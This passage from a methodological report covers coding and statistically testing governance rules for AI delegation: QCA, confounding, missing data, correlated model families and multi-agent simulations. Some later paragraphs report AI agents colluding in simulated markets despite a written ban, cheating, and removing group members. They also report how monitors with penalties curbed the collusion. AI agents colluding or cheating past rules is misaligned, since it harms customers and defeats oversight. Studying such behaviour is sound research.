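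It is also unclear how many offenders the ban will catch, because it requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover message from the AI model. An author who removes these traces can still submit a worthless paper. Campaigners for research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*.

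The vote on Wikipedia's ban was 40 to 2, according to Quartz. This counts as collective choice because ordinary editors could take part, but 42 people are very few for an encyclopedia with more than 7.1 million articles, according to Practice Source's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The codebook should record both whether people could take part and how many did.

The question about graduated sanctions concerns penalties for whoever runs the AI system. In the Dutch case, the parents didn't run it, so the demand for a full year's repayment doesn't count as a missing graduated sanction, though a coder could easily record it as one. Another coder might argue that the parents had a say because they could vote in national elections. Six of the thirteen questions about rules don't apply to this case. Cases like this need a short set of questions for affected people instead: whether anyone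 told them about the system, whether they could see the reasons for a decision, whether they could object, and whether they got a remedy in time.

Coders could disagree about when the arXiv case begins. The endorsement rule changed who may submit, and the ban changed what happens to offenders, so each would normally start a new case. But CERN Courier describes the ban as enforcement of existing rules, and a coder who agrees would code January to September as one case. The period since the cap began is still shorter than the suggested minimum of three months. A dated list of every rule change, stored with the setting rather than the case, would let analysts redraw these boundaries later.

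### The empty fields

Only four of the 24 outcome entries have even a partial answer. For arXiv, the rules in use are also harder to find than the written rules. Six of the thirteen fields for rules in use contain "no information", compared with only two of the fields for written rules.

Coders could easily fill some of these gaps with the wrong figures. For example, they might treat almost 9,000 tickets for 40,363 submissions, or about 220 per 1,000, as a rate of harm, but a ticket may be a simple question, and nobody knows how many of the papers involved AI. Coders could also disagree about the October record. One might decide that arXiv had tried to limit AI-assisted papers and failed, while another might give full marks because submitters had to obey the cap. The codebook should therefore ask in separate fields whether people followed the change and whether it achieved its purpose.

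An old document can mislead in the same way. *Bot policy/Archive 22*, an archived discussion among Wikipedia editors, lists a draft section on appeals against bot approvals. The draft gives a coder a good reason to look for an appeals process, but it doesn't prove that editors adopted one or that it was in force in 2026.

Wikipedia's gaps are probably the easiest to fill, because its discussions, warnings and page histories are public. Coders could look up what happened to editors who broke the ban, and experts could check a random sample of articles from before and after it. For arXiv, someone would have to ask the moderators how many hours they work and how long papers wait. The Dutch inquiries collected much evidence about how officials treated parents. To estimate the harm from the algorithm itself, though, researchers would need to know which families it selected and what happened to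 similar families it did not select.

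## Testing which rules go with good outcomes

To learn whether a rule makes a difference, researchers have to compare groups that have it with similar groups that don't. Suppose a team has coded a hundred delegation settings and wants to know which rules go with keeping collective control. It could start by comparing how often groups with and without each rule kept control. But a hundred cases hold less information than they seem to, and groups that have a rule usually differ from the others in other ways too.

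### Too many combinations for too few cases

Baggio and colleagues had 27 complete commons cases, which could cover at most 27 of the 2,048 possible combinations of eleven principles. A hundred complete cases could cover at most 5% of the combinations. Even if every combination were equally common, a team drawing cases at random would need about 16,800 cases, on average, to see each combination at least once.

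Gaps appear even with far fewer conditions. In *An Introduction to Crisp Set QCA*, Grofman and Schneider (2009) study which conditions go with a generous welfare state in 16 rich democracies. They consider four: a strong left-wing party, strong unions, a corporatist economy (in which unions, employers and the state bargain over policy) and a socially homogeneous population. The 16 countries fill only seven of the 16 possible combinations. Austria and four Nordic countries have all four conditions, while the United States, Canada, Australia and France have none. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland share a combination, but of the three only Switzerland lacks a generous welfare state, so either something outside the four conditions matters or somebody coded a country wrongly.

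Delegation settings will probably cluster too, since a project with careful maintainers may have most of the rules and another project almost none. The team should therefore test only a few conditions at a time. With three conditions, a hundred cases average about 12 per combination, and with five they average about three. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) describes the common safeguard of setting a minimum number of cases a combination needs before it counts. This keeps one odd project from producing a finding, but it also excludes rare combinations.

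Testing even a single rule takes more cases than one might expect. If fifty settings have the rule, fifty don't, and about half of each group kept control, the difference between the two groups' rates has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. A database of this size can detect large effects but will miss most small ones.

### Association, regression and QCA

The team could analyse its cases in three main ways.

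| Method | What it estimates | What it assumes | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | How much more often groups with a rule keep control | The groups are otherwise alike | A first look at any rule | It credits the rule with the effects of something else. |
| Regression | How much a rule adds when other variables stay the same | The analyst chose the right variables and the right way to combine them | Many cases and few variables | It can't separate rules that nearly always occur together, and with too many variables it fits noise. |
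| QCA | Which combinations of rules occur with control | The coding is accurate and no important condition is missing | A moderate number of cases that the team knows well | A few coding mistakes can change the answer. |

For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual form of regression is logistic regression. With two rules, monitoring (M) and sanctions (S), each 1 if present and 0 if absent, it looks like this:

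ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁M + b₂S

Here *p* is the probability that a group keeps control, and b₁ measures how much monitoring changes the odds of that, whether or not the group has sanctions. If monitoring helps only when someone acts on what the monitors find, the equation would still give each rule a moderate separate effect, and a project that adopted monitoring alone would gain nothing. To capture this dependence, the analyst has to anticipate it and add a term for the two rules together, b₃MS.

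Each added term also requires more cases. A common, though disputed, rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per variable. If 30 of the hundred groups lost control, the analyst could include only about three variables, while the codebook has 25 core questions.

QCA looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Rubinson and Ragin (2025), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research*, present it as a formal version of what qualitative researchers already do when they compare a handful of cases in depth. A QCA of the welfare data shows that strong unions and a corporatist economy went with a generous welfare state if the country also had either a strong left-wing party or a homogeneous population. Seven of the nine generous welfare states fit this pattern, and no country that fit it lacked a generous welfare state. A database of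 AI delegation may well contain similar alternatives. A small project might keep control because everyone knows everyone, and a large one because it has monitors and sanctions. Grofman and Schneider also stress that success and failure need separate analyses, because the causes of failure are not always the opposite of the causes of success.

QCA's weakness is its sensitivity to mistakes in the data. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, generated artificial data from a known causal rule with four conditions and checked whether QCA could recover it. With one wrong case among 50, about 30% of the causal claims that QCA supported were false, and with three wrong cases, about 60% were. More data did not help, since one wrong case among 300 still led to about 38% false claims. These runs required perfect consistency, and a consistency threshold of 0.75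 gave better results.

Real data will contain far more than one mistake in fifty. The Arizona State coders had an average alpha of 0.55 before their meetings, and no codebook is likely to remove all such disagreement. The team should therefore begin with simple tables, use regression for a few planned comparisons, and treat QCA as a way to find combinations worth checking. When a combination has mixed results, coders should reread those cases before the team reruns the analysis. The team can also randomly shuffle the outcomes among the cases a thousand times, repeating the analysis after each shuffle. If QCA often finds an equally neat answer in the shuffled data, the original answer is only weak evidence of a real pattern.

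### A gap that mostly disappears

A confounder is something that affects both whether a group has a rule and how the group turns out. The invented example below has 40 settings, some with monitors who answer to the people affected. Members can undo a typical mistake in 22 of the settings but not in the other 18.

| | With accountable monitors | Without them | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All settings that kept control | 16 of 22 (73%) | 7 of 18 (39%) | 34 points |
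| Reversible tasks | 14 of 16 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 points |
| Irreversible tasks | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 17 points |

The very large difference that monitors seem to make across all 40 settings includes the effect of the kind of task. Most groups with monitors delegate reversible tasks, while most groups without them delegate irreversible ones, and groups find it much easier to keep control when they can undo mistakes.

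To compare like with like, the analyst calculates the gap for each kind of task and weights it by the number of settings:

(22/40 × 4.2) + (18/40 × 16.7) ≈ 10 points

Over two-thirds of the original gap is gone. The remaining 10 points have a margin of error of about 27 points either way, so monitors might have no effect here, or they might help about as much as they appeared to in the first row.

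The analyst can't repeat this for every variable in the codebook. Also splitting the settings by the agents' autonomy and the model's tendency to cheat would produce eight kinds of setting, with an average of five cases in each, and some would have no monitored cases. Regression avoids this problem by assuming that monitors have the same effect in every kind of setting. But in the table, monitors seem to help more with irreversible tasks, though with so few cases that may be chance.

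The analyst should not adjust for variables that the rule itself affects. For example, monitors may help because members obey the limit on open requests when somebody is watching. Comparing only groups whose members obey equally well would then hide the benefit of monitoring. It is safe to adjust for things that were in place before the rule, such as the kind of task and the model the group was already using. No adjustment can remove a confounder that nobody recorded, such as an energetic leader.

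### How far missing answers can move a result

Coders could classify resource boundaries in all 69 commons cases, but they could not classify graduated sanctions in 21 of them. Leaving out those 21 cases discards most of what the coders learned about them, and it biases the result if missing answers are more common in some kinds of case than in others.

Baggio and colleagues therefore ran their analysis on the 27 complete cases, then on all 69 with every blank set to "absent", and then with every blank set to "present". If a combination of principles goes with success in all three runs, the blanks probably have little effect on that result.

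The same idea works for a single rule. In a hypothetical set of 20 projects, eight have graduated sanctions, and six of those kept control. Six have none, and two of those kept control. Coders found no information about sanctions in the other six, three of which kept control.

| What the analyst does with the six blanks | Kept control with sanctions | Kept control without sanctions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
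| Leave them out | 6 of 8 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 42 points |
| Set all to absent | 6 of 8 (75%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 33 points |
| Set all to present | 9 of 14 (64%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 31 points |
| Set successes to absent and failures to present | 6 of 11 (55%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | −1 point |
| Set successes to present and failures to absent | 9 of 11 (82%) | 2 of 9 (22%) | 60 points |

In the first three rows, which follow Baggio and colleagues, the gap stays between 31 and 42 points and looks solid. The last two rows go well beyond the two extra runs that Baggio and colleagues call the boundaries of the analysis. The fourth row is plausible. If authors describe the rules of thriving groups more fully, then a rule they leave out of a success probably didn't exist, while a rule they leave out of a failure may have existed unnoticed. A team should report all five rows, and if the gap disappears in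 any of them, it should try to fill the blanks before it codes more cases.

Baggio and colleagues also condense the three runs into a reliability score, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of the three results. They write that this score runs from 0 to 1, but three numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.58, so the score can't fall below 0.42. A combination with perfect consistency in one run that was absent from the other two would still get 0.42, so the separate results are easier to judge than the score.

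In a database of AI delegation, analysts should recode only "no information" answers as absent or present. Recoding "not applicable" answers this way would invent rules for groups that could not have them.

### Forty settings with one model family

Most statistical formulas assume that cases are independent, so that trouble in one project doesn't make trouble in another more or less likely. AI delegation breaks this assumption because nearly all the agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini. The index warns that a price change, an outage or a decline in safety could affect everything built on one family, so two projects with no contact could lose control in the same week for the same reason.

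If *n* settings fall into equal families of *m* settings each, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The within-family correlation, ρ, is 0 if settings that use the same family are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always turn out the same. Suppose that 120 settings fall into three families of 40, and that ρ is only 0.1. The 120 settings then provide only as much information as 120 / (1 + 39 × 0.1) = 120 / 4.9, or about 24 independent settings. The margin of error for the estimated share of settings that keep control would be about 20 percentage points instead of 9.

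Adding settings barely helps. With three families and the same correlation, even 12,000 settings would be worth fewer than 30 independent ones. But if the 120 settings were spread evenly across 12 families, they would be worth about 63 independent ones. The sampling plan should therefore target groups that use less common models, including those whose weights anyone can download.

The loss is smaller for rules that groups choose. If some Claude users have a limit on open requests and others don't, the analyst can compare the two groups, and a bad Claude update affects both. A feature that comes with the product, such as a default that lets agents act without approval, may be the same in every setting in a family. The analyst then has three cases to compare, however many projects the team has coded.

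ρ is also hard to estimate from only three families. A careful analyst would try several values of ρ and report how the conclusion changes. Repeated observations of one project need similar treatment, because a project in spring closely resembles the same project in autumn.

### Rules that follow trouble

A group may adopt a rule because things are going badly. Villagers in India tended to hire guards for forests that were already in poor condition, and maintainers often limit requests when their backlog is at its worst. In data from a single point in time, limits would then go with long backlogs even if the limits worked well.

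Observing projects repeatedly lets analysts see what changes after a rule is introduced. In an invented example, 20 projects introduce a limit in June, and their typical wait for a review falls from 20 days in spring to 12 in autumn. Some of that fall may be due to a new model version that comes out in July and writes clearer requests. In 20 similar projects without a limit, the wait falls from 14 days to nine over the same period. Subtracting that five-day fall leaves three days to attribute to the limit.

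This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both sets of projects would have changed equally without the limit. That assumption can be fragile because the result may depend on how change is measured. In the example, the projects with a limit improved by eight days and the others by five, but in percentages the improvements were nearly the same, at 40% and 36%. The team should choose the measure before it sees the data.

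Coders should collect several measurements from before a rule was adopted, to see whether the month that prompted it was typical or unusually bad. If maintainers act in their worst month, the next month will probably be better whatever they do. Coders should also compare projects over the same dates and, where possible, with the same model version, because behavior may differ more between two versions released months apart than between two groups with different rules.

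Basic QCA handles time poorly because a truth table doesn't record which condition came first. *QCA extensions*, a chapter of an online book, notes that methodologists have discussed this problem at length, but few of their solutions are concrete. A before-and-after table will usually be clearer for questions about timing.

Analysts also need to decide in advance which links between rules and outcomes they will test. Thirteen questions about rules and five outcomes make 65 pairs. If no rule had any effect, about three pairs would still pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and somebody could write a persuasive explanation for each. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2013), an article in *Political Analysis*, attributes problematic QCA findings partly to this inductive approach, in which analysts derive the theory from the data, and partly to measurement error.

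The team should therefore publish a few hypotheses before the outcome coders finish. One, based on the "linchpin" finding from commons research, is that groups whose limits suit their capacity, and whose heavy users contribute more, will have more of their shared resource left after a year than groups with only one of those features. The team should also specify in advance the outcome, the variables to adjust for and how to treat blanks. Analysts can test any other patterns they notice on the next year's cases, which would also show whether those patterns hold for newer models.

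### Assigning the rules

Assigning rules at random avoids both confounding and reverse causation. Researchers can rarely do this with real groups, but they can with matched groups of AI agents, as Törnberg proposes.

Törnberg also suggests factorial designs, which switch several rules on and off in every combination. Four rules make 16 combinations, so ten runs of each would take 160 runs, and each rule would be on in half of them. The experimenter can test combinations that aren't found in real groups. One of Törnberg's examples could test the principle of proportional costs and benefits. Agents that write research papers would have to review other agents' papers before submitting their own, and the experimenter would compare them with agents that review voluntarily. Törnberg already runs a journal for AI agents with a similar rule, so independent researchers should repeat any test of it.

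Several experiments build on GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource such as a fishery. *Draining the Energy Commons* reports that most groups failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to the agents' inability to reason about long-term consequences, and points out that every agent in GovSim has the same role and rights. In a real project, a maintainer can close a contributor's request, but not vice versa.

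In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let AI agents write their own laws. Five agents fish from one lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units a round to stay in the game. In the governed version, the agents propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforces those that pass. Rehm ran eight models five times in each version, with matching starting conditions.

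When fish were plentiful, 30 of the 40 governed groups lasted to the end without anyone starving, compared with 21 of the 40 ungoverned ones. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 21% after correction for Rehm's six comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive. When the lake could not feed everyone, the only group that succeeded was a governed one.

Rehm then tried three changes to the governed groups under scarcity. Letting one agent pass laws without a majority vote raised the number of successful groups from one in 40 to six, an increase that chance could explain. Letting the agents reason for longer raised it to 11, and so did giving the group a stock of savings. But all 11 successful groups with longer reasoning survived by removing members, whereas ten of the 11 with savings kept all five members. A database with a single entry for success would record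 these two changes as equally successful.

The same study also shows what assignment adds. Groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded in seven of seven runs, while those that waited until round six or later succeeded in one of six. Rehm warns that groups healthy enough to pass laws early might have survived anyway. Nobody had assigned the timing, so reverse causation was possible even in a simulation that recorded everything. Rehm did control the timing in a separate test of how agents vote. Agents saw the same law in different forms, and 8% of votes favoured it when the preview named the member it would remove immediately, compared with 55% when the removal would come later. The form of the law is a much more secure explanation for that difference than early removal is for the groups' success.

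In a companion paper to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated market with pairs of AI-run firms 90 times under each of three regimes. Severe collusion occurred in half the runs without governance and in 5.6% of those where a separate system detected coordination and imposed penalties. A written ban in the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement. This is a strong reason for the codebook to separate written rules from rules in use, at least where the members are agents under pressure to make a profit.

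Coders often can't find leadership in documents, but it is easy to vary in a simulation. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) compared groups with no leader, a fixed leader or an elected one. They report that elected leadership raised the groups' welfare by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. But the leaders also see how much each agent actually took and report it to the rest. Some of the benefit over groups without leaders may therefore come from better information, which a project could get from a public log without electing a leader.

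The effect of a rule can also depend on the model. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested five sets of trading rules on the same artificial buyers and sellers. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains when a central mechanism matched all their offers at once, and 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs. A Gemini model achieved 100% under central matching and 35.2% in a continuous auction, where agents arrive one by one and accept or post offers. A Claude model did better in the auction, achieving 81.4% against 63.8% under central matching. Ranking these two rules by testing only one of the models would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the other. All the models date from 2025, and the ranking might differ for newer ones.

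### What experiments with agents leave out

The agents in these simulations are the members of the group, whereas in a delegation setting the members are people and the agents work for them. An experiment can show whether agents respect a limit on requests or copy a cheat that reviewers rejected, but not whether maintainers will burn out, whether contributors will think the limit fair, or whether anyone will still know how to test a release by hand after a year.

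Chupilkin points out that the simulated traders earn no money and don't learn or feel regret as people do, and warns against reading the results as facts about human markets. Faulkner and colleagues also acknowledge limits on using language models to simulate human psychology. Agents can also be far more suggestible than most people. In Rehm's experiments, one sentence of framing raised the share of agents that voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Larger and more realistic simulations would help somewhat, but interactions within groups quickly become complex and costly to study, according to *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*.

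Törnberg adds that an experiment can test whether agents stick to the goals people set, but not whether those goals are legitimate. A rule that makes agents obey a manager perfectly might score well in the laboratory and still leave a firm's customers worse off.

A small field trial could test some questions about people. Suppose 20 software projects all want to limit open requests. Researchers could draw lots to start ten in January and ten in July, then compare the two groups until July. Every project gets the rule it wanted, and its backlog doesn't influence when it starts. A trial this small would detect only a large effect, and the projects that volunteer may be unusually well organised. Still, it could help explain why the database and the simulations disagree. If accountable monitors are associated with control in the coded cases but make no difference to simulated agents, either a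 confounder produced the pattern or the monitors work by changing what people do. A trial that draws lots to decide when each project appoints monitors could show which explanation is more likely.
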